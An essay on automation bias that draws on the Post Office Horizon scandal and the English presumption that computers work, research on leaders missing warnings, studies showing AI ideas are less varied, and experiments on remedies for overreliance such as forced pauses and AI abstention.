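In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Its faults made it look as if money was missing from some branches, and around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted as a result, according to Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

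A system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one account a week for ten years, or 5.2 million accounts in total, and the software shows a false shortfall in one of every 50,000. It would be right about shortfalls 99.998% of the time, but it would still show about 104 false ones. If staff really lost or stole money equally often, half of all the shortfalls would be false. A manager who knew that the computer was almost never wrong about accounts in general would be mistaken to assume the same of the accounts that led to prosecutions.

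Warnings reached the Post Office over several years. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In July 2013 Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm the Post Office had hired, reported that software defects had affected 76 branches. That same month Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had known of bugs and not disclosed them. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and ended its mediation scheme for subpostmasters. It later spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

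The subpostmasters won in the High Court in 2019. Mr Justice Fraser called the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability the modern equivalent of "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found serious failures in investigation and disclosure. A statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He was satisfied that some employees, senior and junior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that Horizon's data was always accurate.

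### Bias, blindness or concealment?

Sir Wyn's phrase covers everything from negligence to full knowledge, and people in the scandal fall at different points in that range. The magistrates, judges and juries who relied on Horizon's figures were wrong, but most of them were not biased by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because they had no access to the contrary evidence. They heard only a subpostmaster's denial, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

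Automation bias fits the investigators better. They treated a shortfall on the screen as a loss in the branch, though they could have asked for the underlying transaction data or considered why so many people with clean records would start stealing. That looks like the weak form. But the investigators worked for the organisation that stood to recover the money, so a wish not to know could also explain their conduct. Their letters and emails could help separate the two explanations by showing whether anyone voiced a doubt before deciding not to look.

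Inattention is no longer a plausible explanation for people who read the 2013 warnings. They had reason to be suspicious and investigators who could look into it. Dismissing those investigators is the kind of deliberate action the American test requires, but the Post Office may have had other reasons for dismissing them, and an English court would apply English law.

Wilful blindness may be too mild a term for the Post Office's conduct. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". Someone who fails to interrogate evidence may not know what it contains, but they can only withhold evidence they already have. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, evidence to the inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs a subpostmaster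 could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting, which is concealment.

In the same organisation, an engineer may know about a bug, a lawyer may avoid asking the engineer, and an investigator may never have heard of it. This makes it hard to say what "the Post Office" knew, and is one reason cases against individuals take so long. The Metropolitan Police are leading a criminal investigation.

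### A law that presumes computers work

English law gave the Post Office an advantage in these trials. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who relied on a computer-generated document to show that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping the rule. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

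According to a summary in Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Commission relied on the fallacy that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. Subpostmasters could not see Horizon's errors. The Post Office had argued for the change when the Commission consulted on it, and the first Horizon prosecutions began the year it took effect.

The presumption is a kind of automation bias written into law, since it requires a court to accept the machine's output unless someone brings evidence against it. That makes sense for most computer evidence, because a trial shouldn't have to stop while an expert certifies the phone that received a text message. But the rule assumes that the person who doubts the machine can find out what went wrong with it. A subpostmaster had no access to Horizon's code, error logs or engineers. The law left the checking to the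 accused, who could barely do it, when the Post Office could have done it easily.

### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence in January 2025. It accepted that changing the presumption could help defendants question computer evidence, but warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow trials, including those for rape and fraud, which often depend on digital evidence. It added that a change would not protect anyone from a party that misleads the court, which it thinks happened in the Horizon cases.

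In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to restore section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. She said that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Chakrabarti withdrew it after the minister hinted at a compromise. By 10 March the government planned to act through the rules of court procedure. Peers thanked the minister but were not satisfied. One said that the plan left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of that day's debate. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it.

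The Labour peer Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon software. By then it had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 Horizon claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

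The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters. The ministry is right that it would not have stopped a determined liar, and an employee might have signed a statement that Horizon was working without knowing any better. But because someone would have had to sign, a manager who had read about the bugs would have had to disclose them or state something false to a court. Under the presumption, the manager could say nothing, and no one had to ask whether the system worked.

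Kidron and JUSTICE both worry about how the presumption will work with evidence from AI. Restoring section 69 would not fully solve that problem, because its test was whether the computer was "operating properly". Horizon was malfunctioning when it showed shortfalls that didn't exist. A language model that invents a court decision is not malfunctioning in that sense, because its makers built it to continue a text plausibly and it is doing so. A prosecutor could truthfully certify that the model was working and that nobody had misused it, and the model's statement could still be false. A useful rule for such evidence would have to test how often that kind of output is true.

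### Is deference worse than neglect?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak and strong automation bias are wrong for different reasons. In the weak form, the operator ought to have known better, given their job and the evidence available to them. As in legal negligence, they intended no harm but failed to take the care the situation required, exposing others to a risk they could have avoided.

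Jovchevski and colleagues object to "epistemic deference", which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. They can't fault operators with the strong bias for inattention, because those operators did look at the contrary evidence. They accept that deferring can be rational when a system does much better than people at tasks that people can't check, or can't check in a reasonable time. They object when an operator has evidence that the output is wrong and follows it anyway. They mention the crews of American Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war, who acted on the system's classification of targets although they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

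Jovchevski and colleagues offer several arguments that this kind of deference undermines a person's autonomy. One relies on a minimal standard of rationality, under which people should not act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible. A loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy, but refuses the loan because a program labels the applicant "high risk", seems to break that standard unless he has changed his mind. He can consistently believe that the applicant looked creditworthy, that the program is usually the better judge, and that the applicant is therefore probably a bad risk. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument covers only some cases of strong bias.

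They also argue that habitual deference weakens people's ability to revise their beliefs, though only under certain conditions. They consider another argument more direct, that a culture of excessive trust in machines wears away people's sense that they are entitled to decide. Both arguments are partly about what happens to people over time, so they need evidence from people who have worked with such systems for years. The colonoscopy study measured skill rather than either of these effects. Junior doctors also defer to consultants for years, and most of them become more willing to decide for themselves, although consultants usually explain their reasons and want their juniors to take over one day.

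Jovchevski and colleagues hold that people who make high-stakes decisions owe it to others to exercise human judgement, whatever effect deferring has on the operator. An applicant with an unusual income can reasonably complain if nobody at the bank considered his case, even if the program's label was right. One objection is that he would rather have the right decision, as would a patient or a defendant. If a machine is right more often than the official, a duty to judge for oneself may mean more wrong decisions.

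One answer is that the duty requires officials to consider the case, but not to prefer their own conclusion. An official who weighs the evidence, compares it with the machine's record and defers for reasons they could explain to the person affected has used their judgement. On that view, the loan officer is still at fault because he ignored a flaw he knew about, but many of the pathologists who changed their estimates did nothing wrong. Weak bias would then often be the worse of the two forms, because nobody considered the affected person's case. Jovchevski and colleagues partly anticipate this when they say that the argument about duty also applies to some extent to weak bias.

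Wilful blindness looks like the weak form from the outside, but it fits neither type, because the person has used their judgement and hidden its conclusion from themselves. The law is right to treat that person more like someone who knows.

Sometimes an operator has no real choice about checking because their employer has already made it. Doctors who prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, can be flagged as overprescribers and may risk their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count it as automation bias when doctors comply for that reason. They make a similar point about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. According to reporting they cite, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each name. If the analysts had no time to verify the names, Jovchevski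 and colleagues argue, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Responsibility for the missing check would then lie mainly with the people who decided how many names each analyst had to approve.

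## Does relying on machines narrow what people can imagine?

AI can improve each person's ideas while narrowing the range of ideas that people produce collectively. Researchers have found this with short stories, toys and new products, mostly using models that developers have since replaced. It is much less clear whether relying on AI makes leaders worse at foreseeing a crisis. The study that raises this question contains little about AI, and it suggests that many leaders had heard the warnings but did not want to act on them.

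### Leaders who missed the warnings

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, the armed group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, Ebola spread through West Africa, hackers attacked Sony Pictures and the price of oil fell by 60%. In 2015 came a refugee crisis in Europe and the discovery that Volkswagen had designed cars to cheat on emissions tests. Nik Gowing, a former BBC news presenter, and Chris Langdon, a former head of the Oxford Research Group, wanted to know why these events had surprised so many governments and companies. In their 2016 interim report, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, they call such events "unthinkables", meaning events that leaders did not consider, or did not wish to consider, before they happened.

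Gowing and Langdon had hoped to interview 15 senior people and ended up with 60, from business, government, the armed forces and humanitarian organisations. Between February and July 2015 they spoke to each leader privately and off the record, for up to 90 minutes. To avoid steering the conversation, they let people talk about the pressures on them for the first 30 or 40 minutes, and usually did not share their own provisional findings until the last third.

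Nine phrases kept coming up: being overwhelmed by multiple, intense pressures; institutional conformity; wilful blindness; groupthink; risk aversion; fear of career-limiting moves; reactionary mind-sets; denial; and cognitive overload and dissonance. Some of these describe the failure more than they explain it, since a leader "in denial" about a danger is by definition one who won't face it. Conformity and fear for one's career are closer to causes. One public servant said that officials and officers get promoted for doing conventional things well. A senior diplomat who saw trouble with Russia coming described repeated instructions to "pipe down, shut up", and went straight to ministers instead.

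Gowing and Langdon use "executive myopia" for a deep reluctance to consider that such an event is even possible. They use "wilful blindness", more loosely than the law does, for deliberately ignoring evidence that already exists. Aron Cramer, who runs an association of companies called Business for Social Responsibility, told them that people explain away "inconvenient truths" that would force them to act against their own interests.

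The two came to think that "unpalatable" was often a better word than "unthinkable". The World Health Organization, for example, rejected a warning about Ebola from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. They distinguish "black swans", which nobody knew to look for, from "black elephants", which people in an organisation know about and ignore. Most of their main cases were black elephants.

### How far to trust the interviews

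Confidentiality probably made the leaders franker, but it also means readers can't tell who said what or judge why. People who accept an invitation to discuss failures of leadership may worry about them more than their colleagues do. The interviewers sensibly held back their provisional findings at first, but agreement after they revealed them is weaker evidence than what people volunteered.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. Suppose analysts warn of 50 events in a year and five of them happen. Someone who looks back from those five will find a neglected warning before each one, and may conclude that leaders should have listened. But a leader who had acted on every warning would have responded to 45 false alarms. Michael Ignatieff, a Harvard professor who spoke to Gowing and Langdon, said the penalties for predicting a disaster that doesn't come are "huge". To learn whether leaders neglect warnings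 unreasonably, researchers would need a sample of warnings from before anyone knew which would come true.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that today's leaders are worse at this than their predecessors, or that organisations with less conformity foresee more. Several interviewees doubted that anything had changed. One chairman said there had always been unexpected events, and Ignatieff warned against thinking the present was unusual in this way.

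Gowing and Langdon later interviewed hundreds of leaders for a book. HR magazine's *Leadership in a VUCA world* (volatile, uncertain, complex and ambiguous) reports that they recorded the interviews with business leaders and had a professor check the analysis. These steps make the quotations more reliable but don't provide a comparison, and the interviews present the views of people at the top. In Wavell Room's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2018), a review of the book, a junior army officer disputes the book's suggestion that reforms by the head of the British Army produced new forums for young soldiers. He says the forums came about because ambitious young people felt that nobody was listening.

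Gowing and Langdon did name some events in advance. In *Groupthink is depriving the West of vision* (2016), they wrote that Britain might vote to leave the European Union and that Donald Trump might become president, and both happened. However, they published the article less than a month before the British referendum, which had only two possible results, and they were arguing that organisations should prepare for these events, not estimating how likely they were.

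### From leaders to machines

The 2016 report mentions AI only in passing, as one of several technologies speeding up change, so applying its account to people who rely on machines is an inference. *AI Is Undermining Leaders' Judgment. Here's What to Do About It*, an article from the business school INSEAD, does make the connection, arguing that AI tools train leaders out of noticing weak signals and out of forming their own view before they defer to a model or a group.

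The inference is plausible partly because overload was among the leaders' main complaints. An executive with no time to read is likely to welcome an AI summary, and will then learn of a faint warning only if the summary includes it. But an executive without AI may not read the full reports either. AI narrows this person's view only if it leaves out more than a human assistant would, and the interviews can't show whether it does.

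Machine outputs might narrow what people can imagine in three ways. People may stay close to the first answer they see. They may not look for possibilities the machine hasn't mentioned. And if many of them consult the same model, they may end up with much the same ideas.

### Staying close to a suggestion

Rosbach and colleagues tried to separate anchoring from automation bias in pathologists. The pathologists' task had a right answer, so moving towards good advice usually helped them. A creative task may have no single right answer, and if everyone moves towards the same suggestion, their ideas become less varied.

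In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which people wrote short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

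Doshi and Hauser warn that writers may anchor on the AI's ideas. Anchoring would make stories more similar, but so would a model that gave everyone similar ideas, even if the writers developed them freely. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what each person would have written without the AI's ideas.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) comes closer to this, because its participants wrote down an initial idea and then refined it with an AI. In some groups the person led and the AI asked questions or made suggestions, while in another the AI led. The researchers used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space, then measured how far each idea lay from the centre of the group's initial ideas.

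Ideas became less varied when the AI made suggestions or took the lead, but not when it asked questions. This suggests that an AI narrows people's thinking more by supplying content than by taking part. The analysis was exploratory, however, and its measure can overstate variety. If a group's ideas all shifted to the same new place, far from the old centre, they would look more varied although they had become more alike. The evidence that ideas narrowed in the suggestion group is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did not in the question group.

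### What the machine doesn't mention

The students in Skitka's experiment often missed an event when their monitoring aid didn't alert them to it, but they at least knew which gauges to watch. Someone who asks a chatbot for the main risks of a plan has nothing comparable to check for a risk the chatbot left out. Admitting ignorance would keep people looking, but people who could ask an AI about films almost stopped saying "I don't know".

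Paper records can have the same effect. A senior figure in health and safety regulation told Gowing and Langdon that everybody wants to see "green lights on risk registers", the lists organisations use to track dangers. A board that reads a page of green lights as proof that nothing is wrong makes the same mistake as a pilot who assumes all is well because there is no alert. This habit is older than AI, though a fluent AI summary might make it worse by looking complete.

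Messeri and Crockett make a similar argument about science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They say AI tools appeal to scientists because they seem to offer greater output and objectivity, but can leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. They told Scientific American that this could produce two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists drift towards the questions that AI can answer, because the tools speed up that work. In a monoculture of the knower, AI replaces human thinkers, and research loses the variety of viewpoints that helps expose false assumptions.

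*AI as a catalyst for transforming scientific research* sets out three illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe. Scientists who use AI to model something may overestimate how well they understand it. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, which is the illusion of exploratory breadth. They may also think that AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, although a tool reflects its training data and its developers.

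The illusion of exploratory breadth is the closest parallel to a leader's unthinkable event, because in both cases people don't notice that part of the field is missing. Messeri and Crockett describe this as a risk, and a change in which questions scientists study would not by itself show that they were under the illusion. Some may know what they are leaving out and think faster progress is worth it.

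Some evidence of narrowing comes from the scientific record. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an analysis of 67.9 million research papers published between 1980 and 2024 as an example of AI helping individual scientists while reducing the variety of research overall. The analysis was observational, so fields with plentiful data may have both adopted AI and narrowed for other reasons. Most of the period also came before chatbots.

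### Many people, one model

The review also reports on an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday creative tasks, such as choosing a gift or designing a toy. Judges rated their ideas as more creative than those of people without AI. When other researchers compared the ideas with each other, those produced with ChatGPT were consistently less varied. In the most extreme case, the toy task, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique (they did not overlap in meaning with another idea), compared with 100% of the human ideas.

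Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied why this happens and how to prevent it. They compared 200 ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4 for products that college students might buy for less than $50. Potential customers said how likely they were to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth.

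GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. The researchers scored each pair of ideas for similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand are similar, for example, while a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack is far from both. The average score was 0.22 for the students' ideas and just over 0.4 for GPT-4's. When an AI rewrote all 400 ideas in the same style, 80% to 90% of the difference remained, so it came mainly from the subjects of the ideas, not the wording. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found less variety among the AI ideas in every comparison.

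They then tried other models and other ways of asking. The table shows diversity, which is one minus the average similarity, for some of these.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, told to write as a different random persona each time | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, given a problem that a student had identified | 0.739 |
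| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini, plain request | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate session | 0.452 |

The last row is the most relevant to many people using the same chatbot. When GPT-4o writes 100 ideas in one conversation, the earlier ideas are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Ideas that each came from a fresh session were the least varied, because the model had no earlier ideas to steer it away from its most likely answer. Students who each typed the same request into their own chat window would be in this position, and none of them could tell that the others had received nearly the same reply.

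Real people don't all type the same request. The random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought the diversity of the AI's ideas close to the students' level, which suggests that people who describe their own circumstances would get more varied ideas. But the researchers did not show the AI's ideas to people and then ask them to invent something, so the table doesn't show how those ideas would affect what people invent.

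Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the sameness comes from a model's training, which rewards likely continuations and so favours familiar associations. Raising a setting called temperature partly counters this by making the model pick less likely words more often. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's diversity score from 0.618 to 0.679, but above 1 the text often turned into nonsense.

Later models generally produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but the improvement was not steady. The reasoning model o3-mini, released in January 2025, repeatedly produced ideas for desk organisers. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025 and is several generations old, so current models may produce more varied ideas or may repeat different ones.

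### Five reviewers and one model

Less variety among product ideas may do a company little harm if the ideas are good. It does more harm when people are looking for dangers, because a group is safer when its members overlook different things.

Suppose five people review a plan and each misses a certain kind of danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it in about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). If they all repeat the answer of one model that also misses the danger 20% of the time, all five miss it in 20% of cases. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the panel is no more likely to catch the danger than one reviewer alone.

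Most people would not repeat a model every time. If each reviewer does so in a share *c* of cases, and otherwise judges independently, then

chance that all five miss = 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8*c*)⁵ + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.2*c*)⁵

The first part covers cases in which the model misses the danger, and the second covers cases in which it doesn't.

| How often each reviewer repeats the model | All five miss the danger |
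|---|---|
| Never | 0.03% |
| A quarter of the time | 0.2% |
| Half the time | 1.6% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 6.6% |
| Always | 20% |

Reviewers who repeat the model only half the time are therefore about 50 times as likely to miss the danger together as independent ones.

Even a much better model can leave a panel of reviewers worse off. If the model misses only 2% of these dangers, a reviewer who switches to it makes a tenth as many mistakes. But a panel that always repeats its answers also misses 2%, about 60 times as many as five independent reviewers would. Doshi and Hauser compare their own result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while the group loses variety. The reviewers face the same dilemma, since none of them has an individual reason to stop using the model. Messeri and Crockett discuss using AI in place of human peer reviewers to assess scientific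 studies, a case to which this applies almost directly.

The example overstates how well people do, however, because human reviewers aren't independent either. Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, told Gowing and Langdon that when the 2008 financial crisis came, no risk manager in the world could remember the last really big one. If everyone with the same training overlooks the same one danger in ten, a panel of them will miss at least 10% of dangers even without a machine. Sharing a model would then do less harm, and a model that learned from other material might catch some of what they all miss.

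Using models from different companies should also make it less likely that they all miss the same thing, as the pooled ideas in the table suggest. But varied ideas don't guarantee independent mistakes. The three newer models that failed on Marcoccia and colleagues' question about a car gave different answers, so anyone who compared them would have had reason to doubt all three. If three risk assessments leave out the same danger, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

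### Asking for alternatives

The same experiments show that AI can widen a search. Asking for one product idea yields a likely one, but asking for many can produce a far wider range than a person would explore alone. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest idea by GPT-4o. As the pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711, so AI may never come close to some ideas.

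Student ideas that were very different from anything GPT-4 had produced tended to be ones customers did not want to buy. This is reassuring for a company, because the products the model missed mostly would not have sold. The result doesn't apply to a search for threats, because a danger that seems far-fetched can still happen.

The way people prompt a model greatly affects how varied its ideas are. Telling GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder made them more alike, because many of the revised products gained the same features, such as a scent. Asking for boldness seems to produce the model's standard idea of boldness. The methods that produced more varied ideas gave the model a different starting point each time, either a new persona, a practical constraint or a problem that a student had noticed. In the last case, a person had already seen that there was a problem, which a leader who misses a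 crisis fails to do. The quiz teams in the study by Gor and colleagues also did well by adding their own knowledge to that of their AI agents.

Asking a chatbot for objections is different from asking it for more ideas, and it may be well suited to the task because nobody's promotion depends on what it writes. Officials told Gowing and Langdon that contradicting a minister could end a career. A 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons had recommended "red teaming", in which a group of insiders argues against the prevailing view, but a senior member of the armed services said staff "weren't encouraged" to do it. A minister could privately ask a chatbot for the case against a policy without putting anyone's career at risk. In the experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, the most popular adviser was the one that argued for the other side, which is some sign that people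 would want this.

This would help most with black swans, where people lack the idea, and less with the elephants. A chatbot could have told a health official in April 2014 that Ebola might spread widely, but Médecins Sans Frontières had already said so. Gowing and Langdon also describe ministers who make clear that they want neither data nor options, and such ministers are unlikely to ask a chatbot for objections.

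## What makes people check?

People follow less of a machine's wrong advice if they have to pause before seeing it, and they seem to follow nearly as much of its correct advice. But on the questions the machine gets wrong, they still do worse than people working alone. Explanations often make people accept more of the machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Warnings are very easy to add, but most of their benefit disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment. A system that gives no answer when its confidence is low gives people less wrong advice to accept, though it may put off some users. Under European law, overseers are expected to stay aware of automation bias, but the evidence that awareness helps is weak.

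A good remedy reduces acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often measure the two separately. A study that reports only how much wrong advice people accepted can make a remedy look effective when it just makes people follow less advice of any kind. Pay and feedback met the standard for a good remedy in the puzzle experiments. But most people never learn whether a particular answer was right, so designers have looked for remedies they can build into the tool.

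### Pausing before the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people to make them think before they decide. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. People picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

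Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Advice at once | 64% | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
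| Advice after a forced pause | 48% | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

Pauses appear to have cut acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about 5. Discrimination (*d′*), the ability to tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. The figures for meals on which the AI was right are estimates, calculated from the other averages and the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

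Pausing made users slightly less accurate when the advice was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve, because right advice was three times as common and the two effects cancelled out. If these estimates are right, a pause would lower accuracy with any tool that is wrong less than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile if the machine's errors do more harm than the user's own. However, the loss on right advice is small enough that it could be due to chance, and if it is, the only drawback of a pause is the time it takes.

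The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People who answer first can also still defer to the machine afterwards, as many players did in the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues.

People rated the systems with a pause as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but were not significantly less willing to use them. However, the more people wanted to use a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they liked could therefore end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

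Requiring people to answer before they see the machine's answer also helps only if they take the task seriously. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for choosing, on more than half of the questions, to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. An employer can't exclude such people, and they could click anything to reach the machine's answer.

### Questions about a chatbot's plan

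Some AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a request, so that users can correct it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan help people catch mistakes. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written. Three of the five contained errors that the researchers had introduced.

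Before giving feedback on a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group answered no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The researchers conclude that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". Their comparison shows only that these questions worked better than the "what if" questions, which may have had no effect or even increased overreliance.

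An adjusted analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the researchers' conclusion. In it, the assumption questions more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions. This may be a coding mistake. The adjusted results reverse the raw order of the four groups. They also show higher accuracy on flawed drafts than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. Both reversals would occur if the statistical model had counted wrong feedback as right. In that case, the assumption questions did improve accuracy compared with no questions, but the researchers would have to confirm the mistake.

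The questions did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks. People again preferred the less effective design and rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

A person can also think hard about an answer without checking it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who relied heavily on a chatbot's wrong answers even though they had questioned them. They paused, rewrote their messages and raised objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One said the chatbot "convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement. These people seem to have sensed a problem, but they took it back to the chatbot instead of looking elsewhere. Requiring people to question an answer is more likely to help if it sends them to other evidence.

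### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research by Bansal and colleagues from 2021, in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong. The explanations did not help people and AI together do better than either could alone. Similarly, in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, an explanation raised the follow rate by about four points for both right and wrong advice.

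In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content.

Explanations can still help when they make an answer easier to check, as some did in Vasconcelos's maze experiments. When a chatbot answers a question about a contract, quoting the sentence its answer depends on, which the reader can compare with the original, is more useful for checking than adding three paragraphs of reasoning that the reader also has to take on trust.

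Links to sources should help for the same reason. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which sources had a more balanced effect than explanations, encouraging people to accept right answers and discouraging them from accepting wrong ones. But this helps only people who use the sources, and very few people open them in everyday searches. Links may also make an answer seem complete. *Is That Clear?* reports that both explanations and sources can make users less willing to ask follow-up questions.

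### Admitting uncertainty

A chatbot could warn its users when an answer is doubtful. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", although the effect depended on the wording. A general drop in trust could produce the same result. Uncertain wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with wrong answers, which depends on how well the model identifies its doubtful answers.

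Showing the AI's confidence as a number may not be enough either. One version of the meal experiment told people how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. When its advice was wrong, these people did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation.

### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which keeps people from following them. Developers have concentrated on when a model should do this. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked how withholding some answers affects people's response to the advice they still get.

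In one experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were good and the rest clearly worse. People answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers compared how often the two groups switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

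| How people rated their own financial skill | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The fall among people with lower ratings was not, and may be chance.

People who thought they were skilled seem to have grown tired of weighing advice. When the AI always advised them, they accepted 57% of its early corrections to their poor choices but only 41% of its later ones. When it sometimes declined to advise, they kept accepting at least 60% and reported about 20% less mental effort. Their belief in their skill mattered more than their actual skill, since how often people chose well without help did not predict how they responded.

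The experiment can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice, because all of the advice was correct. The researchers used only correct advice, and withheld it at random, to separate people's reactions from any improvement in the advice. A real system would be designed to withhold its worst answers. The result for self-rated experts could then be good or bad, because people who accept more advice will also accept more of the remaining errors.

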